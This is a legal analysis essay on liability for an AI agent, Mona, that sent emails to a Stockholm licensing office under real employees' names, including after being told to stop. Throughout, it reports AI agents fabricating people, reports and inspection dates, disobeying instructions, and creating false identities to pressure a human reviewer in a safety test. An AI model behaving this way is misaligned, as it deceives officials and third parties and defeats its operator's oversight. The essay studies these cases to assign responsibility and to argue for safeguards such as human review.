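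The US Supreme Court applied the same principle in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982, available on FindLaw). The society (ASME) published a boiler safety code that 46 states had adopted. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. In 1971 it lost an important customer to Hydrolevel, whose version included a time delay. John James, a McDonnell & Miller vice president, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the part of the code covering these devices.

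James and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code. They worded it to produce an unfavourable answer, and it went out under the name of another McDonnell & Miller vice president. ASME's committee secretary, W. Bradford Hoyt, followed the usual routine and passed the letter to Hardin, who wrote the reply. Hoyt signed the reply and sent it on ASME stationery. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used the reply to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the code.

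The Court held ASME liable under antitrust law even though Hardin had not been trying to benefit ASME. Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for five justices, reasoned that the letter was effective because of ASME's reputation. He also reasoned that if ASME were liable only for conduct it had approved, it would have a reason to know as little as possible about its agents' actions. Chief Justice Warren Burger agreed only with the result, because the jury had already found ASME liable under instructions that required ratification or action on ASME's behalf.

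Hoyt exercised no judgment about the letter's contents, but he did sign it, whereas the café's employees apparently signed nothing, so the case is less like Stockholm than it looks. The Court found apparent authority in Hardin, the actual writer, because ASME let subcommittee chairmen answer inquiries. By the same reasoning, a court could look at the work the operator had given Mona, whatever name appeared on the email. Blackmun also cited an 1888 Minnesota decision against a telegraph company whose agent had committed fraud. The judges there thought that recipients could presume that the company's agents would not knowingly send "a false or forged message". An official who receives an email from a company's own system is in much the same position.

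Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting with two others, argued that the decision made ASME liable without fault for frauds that it could not prevent. ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone, and antitrust law triples the damages. Powell wrote that the majority's reasoning would make ASME liable if a building employee stole its stationery and gave it to McDonnell & Miller.

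Powell was right that the potential damages were severe, but his stationery example is unconvincing. ASME has not authorized a thief with headed paper to answer anything, and the cases that Young later collected suggest that stationery alone is weak evidence of authority. Mona is closer to Hardin than to the thief, because the operator had assigned it the correspondence. Prevention was also more practical than Powell allowed. ASME responded to the lawsuit by publishing its interpretations, which exposed some errors. A café operator with one AI agent has far fewer letters to check.

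Even so, § 7.08 would be difficult to apply to the café. It requires a tort by an agent, and a program cannot commit a tort because it owes no legal duties. A court would have to extend the rule to wrongs carried out by software, or find a human who had committed a tort. Someone would also have to have suffered a loss. Hydrolevel did not have to be deceived, since it lost sales when its customers believed the letter. A rival bar that lost trade because officials believed Mona's emails could make a similar argument, but it would need its own legal claim, as Hydrolevel had under the antitrust statutes.

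### Limits of the doctrine

Apparent authority can bind the operator to a promise, but it does not penalize the lie about who made it. If the café does stop serving at ten, the office gets what it was promised, even though Mona signed someone else's name. Holding the operator to a false statement of fact achieves less. If the email said that a particular employee would supervise the bar, attributing that statement to the operator would not make the employee supervise it. The attribution could still matter if the office later considered cancelling an approval.

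Formal requirements can also defeat apparent authority. Under § 3.02, if the law requires a signed document to prove an agent's authority, the principal is not bound without one, although an outsider who relied on apparent authority to their detriment can sometimes hold the principal bound anyway. Section 3.04(3) adds that when someone must perform an act personally, an agent's performance does not count. If a licensing statute required a manager to sign a personal declaration of fitness and Mona typed the manager's name, the operator would have filed an invalid form.

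### The position of the named employee

The email does not bind the employee whose name Mona used. Under § 3.03, a manifestation has consequences for the person who makes it, and this employee made none. Even a genuine email would ordinarily bind only the company, because the employee would have been writing on its behalf. The main difference is that an employee who had really lied to the office could be personally liable for any resulting loss, because, as H2O explains, agents are always liable for their own torts. This employee committed no such tort because they did not write the email.

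If the employee agreed to let Mona use their name, however, the office could argue that they had adopted the message or had helped to mislead the office, depending on what they knew. If Mona made a commitment on the employee's personal account, such as a promise to repay a debt, an employee who discovered this and said nothing might also be estopped under § 2.05 if the office then relied on the commitment. The employee's safest response is to tell the office promptly and in writing that the message was not theirs.

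Proving that may be difficult. DAC Beachcroft noted that missing logs had hampered an investigation of one company's email system, and recommended an early forensic examination after such frauds. In a case like the café's, the useful records would show which account sent the message and whether Mona or a person was using it. The operator would normally hold those records, but it might prefer the office to believe that a human wrote the email.

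### Swedish rules on authority

Sweden's Contracts Act leads to broadly similar results. Under section 10, an employee whose position carries authority by law or custom can bind the employer within the limits of that authority. If the employee disobeys instructions, section 11 protects the employer only where the outsider knew or should have known about the breach. Swedish courts may also find authority where a principal has knowingly tolerated someone acting for it. Under all these rules the representative is a human or a company, so a court would have to extend them to Mona or treat its messages as the operator's own. As in the United States, a false signature does not bind the person whose name was used.

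Under section 25, anyone who acts as a representative without authority must compensate outsiders for the resulting loss. The named employees did not act as anyone's representatives in these emails, and Mona cannot owe compensation, so there is no obvious defendant under this section.

The Contracts Act deals mainly with private transactions, and an application to a city office also falls under the Administrative Procedure Act of 2017. That law lets an authority ask a representative for a power of attorney, or ask a sender to confirm a document. If the licensing office had emailed the same mailbox for confirmation, Mona could have answered in the employee's name again, so a telephone call to the employee would have been a better check.

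## Employer liability for wrongs done in the course of work

Under respondeat superior, an employer must pay for a wrong that its employee commits on the job, regardless of what outsiders believed about anyone's authority. This holds even if the victim had never heard of the employer and the employer had done everything reasonable to prevent the wrong. The rule would be very useful to anyone who lost money because of an email like Mona's, but it applies only to employees.

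### A human manager in Mona's place

If Andon Labs had hired a human manager to run the café, and the manager had written to the licensing office under two colleagues' names, Section 2.04 of the American Law Institute's Restatement would make the company, as employer, liable for any tort the manager committed within the scope of employment. Under § 7.07(2), employees act within that scope when they perform assigned work or engage in conduct that the employer controls. An act falls outside it only when it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

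The manager's emails would be within the scope of employment because dealing with the licensing office was part of the job, and the manager used a colleague's name to get the café a faster reply. An employee who lies to speed up the employer's application is still doing the employer's work.

Telling the manager to stop would probably not change this. Liability under section 7.07(2) depends on what work the employee was doing and for whose benefit, and the section does not mention permission. If a prohibition were enough, an employer could avoid liability by forbidding its staff to commit torts. The order might still matter as evidence, for instance if the manager carried on out of spite, because the later emails might then no longer have been meant to help the café. But if the manager sent a second email about the same licence for the same reason, that would still be the same work.

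Courts are more cautious about holding employers liable for deliberate wrongs than for careless ones, and often treat deliberate wrongs as the employee's responsibility alone. Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, lists three exceptions: the employer specifically authorized the act, the act arose naturally from the job, or the employee wanted to serve the employer. The manager's emails fit the third exception.

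### Frolic and detour

When an employee temporarily strays from the job, courts distinguish a detour from a frolic. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) explains that a detour is a minor deviation from which the employee is expected to return, so the employer remains liable. A frolic is a substantial departure for personal purposes, which ends the employer's liability. A delivery driver who goes two streets out of the way for coffee is on a detour, while one who drives to another city to see a friend is on a frolic.

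If the café's manager added a private question to an email about the licence, that would be a detour at most. It would be a frolic for the manager to use the café's mailbox and a colleague's name to apply for a licence for a friend's bar. Nothing reported about Mona resembles the second example, since its emails went to the office that handled the café's own alcohol licence.

### Replacing the manager with software

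Mona meets part of the definition of an employee. Section 7.07(3) defines an employee as an agent whose principal controls, or has the right to control, how the work is done. Andon Labs could rewrite Mona's instructions at any time, which is more control than most employers have over their staff. Unpaid work also counts under the section, so Mona's lack of wages does not matter.

However, an agent in law has to be a person, and a program has no legal duties to breach. The program that wrote the emails was therefore not the café's employee, and it committed no tort for which the café could be liable as an employer.

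The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce also concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI tool, because vicarious liability requires another legal person who is liable, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's summary, *AI and liability*. The Taskforce, chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published its statement on liability for AI harms on 7 July 2026 (Fountain Court, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). The statement is guidance and does not bind courts.

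SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* points out that an employer may still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI negligently. If a member of Andon Labs' staff carelessly gave Mona unrestricted use of a mailbox, and so breached a duty to someone who lost money, the company could have to pay for the employee's negligence. The claimant would first have to show that a human had been careless.

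The difference could determine whether a supplier recovers its losses. Suppose a human manager, posing as a colleague, emails a beer wholesaler and falsely says that the café has its licence. The wholesaler turns away another buyer to reserve stock and loses money. Under respondeat superior, the café's operator must pay, however carefully it chose and supervised the manager. If Mona sends the same email, the wholesaler generally has to prove that the operator was itself at fault, for example through careless supervision. Giving the job to a program therefore reduces the operator's liability, although the wholesaler loses the same amount.

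### The elements of deceit

Mona's conduct best matches the tort of deceit, also called fraud. A claimant usually has to prove a false statement, knowledge that it was false or recklessness about its truth, an intention that someone rely on it, justified reliance and a resulting loss.

An email signed in the name of someone who did not write it is false about its author, so the first element is present. The next two, knowledge and intent, would be easy to prove against the human manager. PYMNTS gives a faster reply as the reason for Mona's emails, and a manager who had written down that reason would have come close to admitting both.

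Mona's reasoning does not have the same effect, because the law does not recognize a program as knowing or intending anything. The claimant has to find the required state of mind in a human. The law firm Freshfields reports the UK taskforce's view that a chatbot's false statement can amount to deceit only if the chatbot's developer or user meant the statement to be false, or was reckless about its truth, and also wanted someone to believe it.

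No one at Andon Labs is reported to have known about the first email in advance. Before the second, someone had told Mona to stop, which suggests they did not want officials to be misled. A claimant could argue that Andon Labs was reckless to let Mona keep writing to the office without checks, but would need evidence that staff knew the order might fail. That argument would be much stronger if Mona had sent a third email.

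Reliance and loss would be hard to prove even against a human manager, since the city loses almost nothing by replying sooner. On the known facts, the office would probably lose a deceit claim against the manager, and the employer would then have no tort to answer for. The difference between human and software employees matters only when a lie causes someone a loss, as in the wholesaler's case.

The wholesaler might instead claim negligent misrepresentation, as Moffatt did against Air Canada, because that claim requires no intent to deceive. A false statement that the café has a licence could qualify, but the wholesaler would have to prove that the operator was careless.

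### Claims by the named employees

A rival bar would also have difficulty suing for deceit, because the emails deceived the licensing office, not the bar. The two employees are in a better position because they can complain about the use of their names without having relied on anything.

Many US states allow a claim for appropriation of a person's name. In California, the common-law claim requires that the defendant used the plaintiff's identity to its own advantage, without consent, and caused an injury. The advantage need not be commercial, and California courts have held that a mistake is no defence to commercial appropriation. The absence of human intent may therefore matter less for this claim than for deceit. The instrument view also helps the employee, because if Mona's emails are the operator's own correspondence, the operator used the name.

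The operator could reply that it gained nothing from using these names, since any human name would have worked. This is a reasonable argument against large damages, but it is a weak one against liability because Mona passed the emails off as coming from real staff, whom an official could have looked up or already known. The employee would still have to show some injury, such as distress, time spent correcting the record or a damaged relationship with the office.

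Other rules on misuse of a name are narrower. California's Civil Code § 3344 covers knowing use of a name in products, advertising or selling, and New York's statute covers advertising and trade. Neither fits an email to a licensing office well. Defamation requires a statement that harms someone's reputation, and merely asking when a permit will be ready does not. If Mona had given a false assurance in an employee's name, the official might later have thought the employee was a liar, making a defamation claim more plausible. In England, the taskforce's final statement uses what Mishcon de Reya calls a "participation or authorisation" approach to decide who has published defamatory material. An operator that had forbidden impersonation would presumably deny authorizing the email, and the employee would answer that the operator had provided the mailbox and assigned the correspondence.

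### Treating the program as an employee

Lior would close the gap by treating AI systems as if they were employees and making the humans behind them strictly liable, that is, without proof of fault. An AI system has no money to pay damages, and its victims can do little to protect themselves. The person who controls it can train it better, buy insurance or use it less. Lior argues that negligence law has little influence on how much people use a risky system, because liability depends only on whether they used it carefully. A café that had to pay for every harmful false email might decide not to automate some of its correspondence.

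Lior identifies the liable person by asking who was best able to supervise and direct the system. In one of her examples, a security robot runs over a small child in a shopping centre. The centre would be liable if it set the robot's route and could monitor it, and the designer would share liability if it knew of the fault and failed to update the software. In the Stockholm case, this test points mainly to Andon Labs.

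Under this proposal, frolics would disappear. Human employees have private lives, but Lior argues that AI systems exist only to serve their users. The danger is therefore "excessive loyalty", in which a system takes extreme measures to complete its task. This describes an agent that impersonates a colleague to get a licence faster, but it is less convincing as a claim about every AI system. Yao describes a coding agent that reportedly published a personal attack on a software maintainer in February 2026 after its contribution was rejected, and it is hard to see how that served its operator.

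Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, object, much as Desai and Riedl do, that an AI agent cannot genuinely agree to act for anyone. Lior answers that the comparison between an AI system and a servant does not have to be exact. She admits that there is "something inherently false" about calling an AI system a servant, and that the human's liability would technically be primary, not vicarious. She uses the comparison to support strict liability. That is a coherent reason for a legislature to adopt the rule, but a judge applying § 7.07 as it stands would still lack the employee that the section requires.

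A second objection is that strict liability would discourage useful applications. Lior discusses a proposal by legal scholar Yavar Bathaee to apply respondeat superior only to autonomous AI used in critical settings, or where failures are likely to harm outsiders. A café's permit emails might well fall outside those categories. Lior replies that the boundary is unclear, and that opaque systems can put outsiders at risk whether or not the setting is critical. The wholesaler's loss supports her reply, since a routine business email caused it.

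### Replacing the missing intent

Because a program has no state of mind, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose two alternatives in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. The law could presume that an AI system intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Alternatively, where a rule requires recklessness, knowledge or purpose from a human, the law could require reasonable care from the people who design, maintain and use the program.

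Ayres and Balkin argue that the law often requires proof of a guilty state of mind in order to protect human freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, for example, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors in online threat cases to prove that the defendant had some understanding that the words were threatening. Otherwise, fear of punishment might discourage lawful speech. A program has no such freedom to protect. One could object that its operator does, and might abandon a useful system if every false statement led to a lawsuit. Ayres and Balkin's standard partly addresses this objection, because an operator that took reasonable precautions would not be liable.

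That answer creates a more serious problem. Ayres and Balkin say that replacing a human with an AI agent should not reduce a person's duty of care. But an employer is liable for a manager's lies even if it took every precaution, so a reasonable-care standard for Mona would leave the operator better off than that employer. Ayres and Balkin's presumption of intent could solve this. If the law presumed that Mona intended the wholesaler to believe its email, the operator could be liable as Mona's principal even if it had been careful. The essay does not say which solution should apply to fraud. Its two detailed applications, defamation and copyright, mostly rely on reasonable care.

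Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, go further and argue that courts should sometimes treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. In their view, legal intent has never been a simple report of what happened in someone's mind. Courts infer it from behaviour, and they attribute it to companies, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay suggest five factors:

- how far the system chose its own methods
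- whether it kept pursuing a goal despite obstacles
- whether its design encouraged people to rely on it
- how difficult its behaviour is to explain
- how risky the setting was

The first two factors are strong in Mona's case. Published accounts suggest that Mona came up with the impersonation itself, and it switched to a second name after being told to stop. The third factor is weaker because no one is known to have designed Mona to pose as staff. A court applying these factors could still plausibly treat the emails as intentional lies. On Gervais and Nay's view, the operator would then be responsible through respondeat superior.

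The paper supports the argument with two experiments. In the first, an AI agent had to build a small web server despite faults introduced by the test environment, such as missing software and denied permissions. It never switched to a different goal in 50 trials, although it sometimes gave up. In the second, pairs of agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. The agents invented budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. This is useful evidence that an agent may lie for its user without being told to, so an operator should expect it. The experiments are less informative about Mona's second email, because the obstacles in the first experiment were technical faults, not an order to stop using a particular method.

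Gervais and Nay address the objection that attributing intent to software makes it a legal person. They reply that a court can attribute intent for one purpose, such as a tort claim, without doing so for others. Responsibility stays with a human or company, and the software gains no rights. This is persuasive, but their comparison with companies has a weakness, because a court that finds a company knew something usually relies on what the company's employees knew. At Andon Labs, perhaps nobody knew about the first email until Mona had sent it, in which case the court would have to attribute to the company a state of mind that no human had.

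They would reply that the law constructs intent when it has a good reason to, and that an operator who delegates broad discretion should bear the risk. A court could accept this, but it would be making new law. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), a commentary from the law firm Jones Walker, notes that the five factors are not yet a recognized legal test.

### When a program departs from its task

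Yao adapts the idea of a frolic to software. Under this proposal, an AI agent that replaces its user's goal with another has "drifted", much as an employee on a frolic abandons the job. The user would no longer be vicariously liable, and the developer would become strictly liable for a defective design. Courts would use the system's logs to find when the agent departed from its task.

Mona's emails are not drift under Yao's test, which depends on whether a human set an overall goal and whether a chain of ordinary steps connects that goal to the harmful act. Andon Labs wanted the café to operate, the café needed permits, and Mona used an employee's name to get an answer about one. Yao classes this as an unauthorized means to an authorized goal. It would be closer to drift if Mona had written in an employee's name to promote a political cause that nobody had mentioned.

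Yao compares an AI agent that uses unauthorized means to an independent contractor, who receives a goal and chooses how to reach it. A client is generally not liable for a contractor's wrongful methods. In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and overnight it agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. Yao would place liability for such acts mainly on the developer or deployer that failed to limit what the agent could do.

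Andon Labs both set Mona's goal and deployed it, so it would probably remain liable as the deployer. For ordinary users, however, the contractor comparison creates a bad incentive, because the less guidance they give their software, the more it resembles a contractor and the less they are liable for. The comparison also fits § 7.07 poorly, because an employer needs only the right to control the work, even if it rarely uses that right. Yao replies that users share the blame if they knowingly grant wide autonomy or ignore warning signs. That argument would apply better to the second email than to the first.

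Drift raises a different problem in California, where a defendant may not argue that AI caused the harm autonomously. An operator that blamed a "computational frolic" would be arguing nearly the same thing. Yao reads the statute as ruling out autonomy only as a standalone defence, and would still give the victim a claim against the developer if a court accepted that the software is a defectively designed product. Yao acknowledges that no one has yet tested the framework against court decisions.

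### Employer liability in Sweden

Swedish employers are also liable for injury and property damage that their employees cause through fault or neglect at work, but they are liable for purely financial loss only if the employee caused it through a crime. This rule is in chapter 3, section 1 of the Tort Liability Act, as amended by Svensk författningssamling's *SFS 2022:754* (2022). A committee of Riksdagen, Sweden's parliament, has described it in the same terms.

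If a human manager in Stockholm had deceived the beer wholesaler, the operator would therefore be liable under this section only if the lie was a crime, such as fraud. A careless statement would normally not be enough, although the Swedish Supreme Court has sometimes allowed claims for financial loss without a crime. If Mona replaces the manager, there is no employee who could have committed a crime. The operator's liability for human and software workers therefore differs in Sweden too, but the difference affects fewer claims because the rule for humans is already narrow.

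The Act's concept of employee is broader than that of ordinary employment law and includes others who work for someone in circumstances similar to employment. *Vem svarar principalen för* (Karlsson, 2023), a student thesis at Lund University, examines whether this covers people who find work through gig platforms. Extending it to software would be a much larger step, since even the disputed cases concern human workers.

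The named employees might have a stronger claim under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which applies in Sweden. Their names are personal data, and a company that uses such data unlawfully must compensate people for the resulting damage, including distress, unless it proves that it was not in any way responsible. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that a company cannot avoid liability merely by showing that someone acting under its authority ignored its instructions. The case concerned human staff, but it would be odd if an ignored instruction excused a company more easily when the worker was a program. The employees would still have to prove actual damage, and compensation for a few misleading emails would probably be small.

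## The operator's own negligence and acceptance of the result

Because Mona was not an employee, someone who lost money through its emails would normally have to sue the operator for the operator's own negligence. The claimant has to show that the operator owed them a duty to take reasonable care and breached it, that the breach caused harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm.

To decide whether there was a breach, a court compares what the operator did with what a reasonable operator would have done, given what it knew or should have known at the time. American courts sometimes use a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which Judge Learned Hand reasoned that failing to take a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose checking an email costs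 50 kronor of someone's time, and an unchecked email has a one in a hundred chance of costing a supplier 20,000 kronor. The expected loss is 200 kronor, which is more than the 50 kronor for checking, so it is careless not to check.

Courts rarely have such exact figures, but under the formula the two impersonations still need separate treatment, because after Mona had used one employee's name, another impersonation was more likely, while checking an email took no more effort than before.

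Causation is hard to prove because a claimant must show harm that an honest email would not have caused, such as a cancelled inspection. The time an official spent answering would not be enough, since the same question would have taken about as long to answer if Mona had asked it under its own name. In California the operator could not argue in its defence that Mona had caused the harm autonomously, but it could still dispute that the false part of the email caused the harm.

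### Negligent supervision of a program

Negligent supervision is a separate ground for direct liability. Under § 7.05 of the Restatement of Agency, a principal is liable if its carelessness in selecting, training, retaining, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent harms someone. A bar that keeps a doorman it knows is violent can be liable if he assaults a customer, even if he acted on a private grudge and respondeat superior would not apply.

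§ 7.05 does not make the operator liable for poor supervision when it lets Mona write to officials unchecked, because the section covers only legal agents and Mona is not one. Courts in some states, including Iowa, also require the supervised employee to have committed a wrong that the victim could sue over, and Mona does not meet that condition either.

An older rule, section 307 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, avoids both problems. The Restatement (Second) is the American Law Institute's earlier summary of the law on civil wrongs. Under section 307, it is negligent to use an instrument, "whether a human being or a thing", that the user knows or should know is so incompetent, inappropriate or defective that using it creates an unreasonable risk to others. A court could therefore consider what the operator knew or should have known about its agents without classifying Mona.

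### Warning signs before the first email

Andon Labs knew more than most operators, because it studied the failures of AI agents as part of its business. Its *Safety Report* (2025), published almost eight months before the café opened, describes seven vending machines that the company's agents ran in the offices of AI and technology companies. Andon Labs watched for deception and for problems such as "sending inappropriate emails". It concluded that its agents were not ready to manage businesses by themselves.

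Two incidents in the report resemble the later emails. When someone from Andon Labs asked an agent who made sure prices were fair, it described a pricing team that did not exist and then named four members. When asked for the latest monthly safety inspection report, which did not exist either, the agent made up an inspection date, findings and a link to the file. If an agent sent a fabricated report like this to a fire authority, it could do much more harm than a false signature.

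Andon Labs had seen similar behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the two companies had the AI model Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. According to The Decoder, Claude described a fictional business deal with "Sarah", a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and claimed to have signed contracts in person. It also told customers it would wear a blazer and tie to deliver their orders.

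Andon Labs then put an agent called Luna in charge of its own San Francisco shop. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna claimed to have signed the shop's lease, which legally required a human notary. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, Luna did not tell job candidates that it was an AI until they pressed it, for example by asking it to turn on its camera. It was no more open with suppliers. The press coverage listed in OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), another AI-generated entry in the incident monitor, dates from 11 April, a week before the café opened. Mona may already have written its first email by then, but Andon Labs did not depend on press coverage to know what its own agent was doing.

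The operator could answer that none of this involved signing a real employee's name. The safety report's published examples also come from models other than Gemini. Andon Labs thought nearly all the deception it had found was meant to please customers, whereas Mona was trying to hurry an official.

These differences matter if the court asks whether the operator should have expected an agent to impersonate a colleague to a regulator. But negligence law generally requires only that the type of harm be foreseeable, not the exact way it happens. Andon Labs had good reason to expect that an agent would mislead outsiders about who was behind the business. This broader description of the risk seems fairer, because the same check would catch both an invented employee and a borrowed name. A court could therefore reasonably find that the first email was foreseeable, although this is far from certain.

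If the safety report is used as evidence, Andon Labs' candour could make the company easier to sue than one that never looked for deception and so has no such record. The legal test reduces this problem because it covers what a reasonable operator should have known as well as what the defendant did know. Other operators can also read the report, which makes it harder for them to plead ignorance.

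### Tests of other agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which twenty researchers spent two weeks probing AI agents that had email accounts, chat access and control of their own virtual machines. In one trial, a researcher changed their display name to that of an agent's owner. The agent noticed that the account's underlying ID was different and refused to obey. When the researcher opened a new private channel under the same name, the agent had no access to its earlier suspicions. It accepted the impostor as its owner, deleted its own memory files and reassigned administrative access.

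That agent was the victim of an impersonation, so the trial is only indirect evidence about Mona. It does show that what an agent learns in one conversation may not carry over to the next. If someone at Andon Labs told Mona in a chat message to stop, and Mona wrote its emails in a separate session, the order might not have carried over either.

Another trial helps the operator, who might expect from it that a modern model will avoid impersonation without being told. A researcher asked an agent to send an email that appeared to come from the researcher's own address, and presented this as a technical challenge. The agent refused, called it unethical and often illegal, and still refused when the researcher said it was a harmless exercise. However, the researcher had openly asked for a forged sender address, whereas Mona came up with the false names while working on something else. A model that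 recognizes forgery in a request may still miss it in its own draft. The same caution applies to a test in which Fortune (2026) staff showed a fake letter on hotel letterhead to Vendo, an Andon Labs agent. Vendo rejected the letter, but it was judging someone else's document.

The best-documented case of an AI agent inventing people to win an approval comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models. In July 2026 it ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get a harmful change accepted into a public software project by creating several false identities and using them to press a human reviewer for approval. Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone. The reviewer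 refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

This test cannot show what Andon Labs should have foreseen in the spring, because it took place months later. ABC News' *AI models used fake identities to trick humans in cyberattack* (2026) dates the test's disclosure to 5 August. The test is relevant to anyone who has set up an agent since then.

AISI's security test is weak evidence of how often an agent will lie in ordinary office work. AISI had disabled the developers' filters against misuse and given the agents open internet access. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules, although agents also misbehaved in some runs without that mistake. One model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, most of them part of a single line of activity. The test therefore does not show that about 8%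 of permit applications handled by AI agents will contain a lie.

The test shows that an agent may turn to deception when it needs a human's approval to reach its goal. Mona did something similar, though much milder, while running a café. An operator could point out that AISI itself had not anticipated such severe behaviour, and had not thought it clearly necessary to tell the agents to avoid manipulating people. That would be a good argument if the operator's agent had run an elaborate campaign with several false identities. It is much less convincing for a false signature, particularly from a company with Andon Labs' records.

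### Relying on an order to stop

By the time of the second email, someone knew that Mona had impersonated an employee, so the operator did not have to predict anything. The remaining question is whether telling Mona to stop was a reasonable response.

Telling a human employee to stop is often enough, because employees usually remember a direct order and know they could lose their jobs for ignoring it. Andon Labs had evidence that its agents were less dependable. Its safety report lists giving discounts "while being explicitly instructed not to" as a common mistake, and says that agents sometimes made false statements because the correct information no longer fitted in their context window. Shapira and colleagues saw an agent declare more than a dozen times that it was done responding, then reply to the next person who addressed it. Any promise by Mona to stop would therefore have been unreliable.

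The operator could reply that this was the first time Mona had disobeyed this order, and that Andon Labs had found reminders useful for keeping agents on track. If Mona sent the second email an hour after the order, the operator had little time to build a new safeguard, although suspending Mona's email access should have taken minutes. If a week had passed, the operator would have almost no excuse. No published account gives the interval, but either way, the case for negligence is much stronger than it was for the first email.

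In US federal courts, a claimant cannot use a precaution taken after a harm to prove that the defendant was negligent beforehand. The order to stop would therefore not help to prove negligence over the first email. But it came before the second email, so a claimant could use it there to show that the operator knew about the danger.

### The available precautions

The most thorough precaution was for a person to read Mona's emails to authorities before they were sent. A reviewer might have caught false statements as well as the borrowed name. Andon Labs had already done this with an earlier vending machine agent. A customer who pretended to have a million dollars to spend asked that agent to find new algorithms, and it drafted an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The email failed human review and was never sent.

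Andon Labs also required a human to complete purchases, which prevented a loss when users copied an employee's chat profile and persuaded an agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each. The company planned to keep a human involved in "high-stakes tool calls", meaning consequential actions that an agent takes through other software. It has not said whether it considered emails to a licensing office to be high-stakes. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, argues that a human operator should be involved whenever such an agent takes outbound actions that affect other people.

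A simpler safeguard would have been for the email system to add a fixed signature to every message stating that Mona, an AI agent, had written it. Mona could still have introduced itself as an employee, but an official would at least have seen the contradiction.

The operator could also have denied Mona access to official channels, so that it could draft letters to authorities but only a human could send them. That would be the most reliable option if the human read the drafts. It would slow the work down and conflict with Andon Labs' aim of running organizations without humans in the loop. A court is unlikely to give that aim much weight, since the officials had not agreed to take part in the experiment.

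None of these ideas was new. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2023 list of safe practices for AI agents that already included human approval for high-stakes decisions and identifiers that trace an agent to a human. AISI concluded from its own incident that containment should not depend on a model complying with its limits. A café that writes to a handful of authorities would need very little time to review its official mail. The operator was arguably careless to omit this review before the first email, and its reliance on an instruction alone after that email is hard to defend.

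### Accepting the act afterwards

An operator that took every precaution might still become responsible through ratification, which means accepting an unauthorized act afterwards so that it counts as authorized. Under § 4.01 of the Restatement of Agency, a principal can ratify an act expressly or through conduct that lets others reasonably assume it consents. For example, a company ratifies a contract that its salesperson signed without authority if it knowingly keeps the customer's payment.

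Under section 4.06, a ratification does not bind a principal that did not know the material facts, although a court may decide that a principal that suspected a problem and chose not to ask took the risk. Whoever told Mona to stop knew about the false name but may not have read the whole email. If the email also contained a false assurance about the kitchen, the operator would not have ratified that assurance unless it knew about it.

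Keeping an approval is good evidence of ratification if the operator knows how Mona obtained it. Suppose the office granted a licence because "an employee" had confirmed that the kitchen met the rules, and the operator then read the email and kept selling alcohol under the licence. Section 4.07 does not allow a principal to ratify only part of an act, so the operator could not keep the licence while disowning the statement that secured it.

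Letting an application proceed is weaker evidence of acceptance. The operator presumably wanted the licence before Mona impersonated anyone, and it can continue with its own application while disapproving of the signature on one email. If that email only asked for an update, the operator has no improper benefit to return. Silence would look much more like acceptance if the operator knew a false assurance was still in the file and let the office rely on it. To avoid this, the operator should tell the office which statements were unauthorized and ask it to decide without relying on them.

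Andon Labs publicly described the impersonation as a failure, which suggests that it did not accept what Mona had done. But its post of 4 May also shows that it knew about the false names by then, so it would struggle to plead ignorance if it later kept an approval that depended on them.

Ratification may not apply to software, because § 4.03 covers an actor who "acted or purported to act as an agent". If a court treats the emails as the operator's own correspondence, the operator has nothing to ratify. The doctrine is most useful where an operator insists that its software went beyond what it had authorized.

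The operator can accept the message as the company's, but only the employee can ratify the signature as their own, and even that may not always be possible. In *Brook v Hook* (1871), an English court held that a man could not ratify his forged signature on a promissory note, because the forger had not claimed to be acting for him. American commercial law, however, allows people to ratify unauthorized signatures on such documents. An employee who discovers an email like Mona's should therefore not tell the office, out of loyalty to the company, that they wrote it.

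### Losses that negligence does not cover

Even a clearly careless operator may owe nothing, because negligence law mainly protects people from physical injury and damage to property. Someone who has lost only money usually has no claim in negligence. But if an agent sent a fire authority an invented inspection report, customers later hurt in a fire could sue, provided they could prove that a real inspection would have prevented their injuries.

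Courts impose this limit partly because one careless act can cost very many people money. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had suffered no injury or property damage but had lost income when a leak from a gas storage facility drove residents away. A bar that lost trade because Mona's café opened sooner would be in much the same position.

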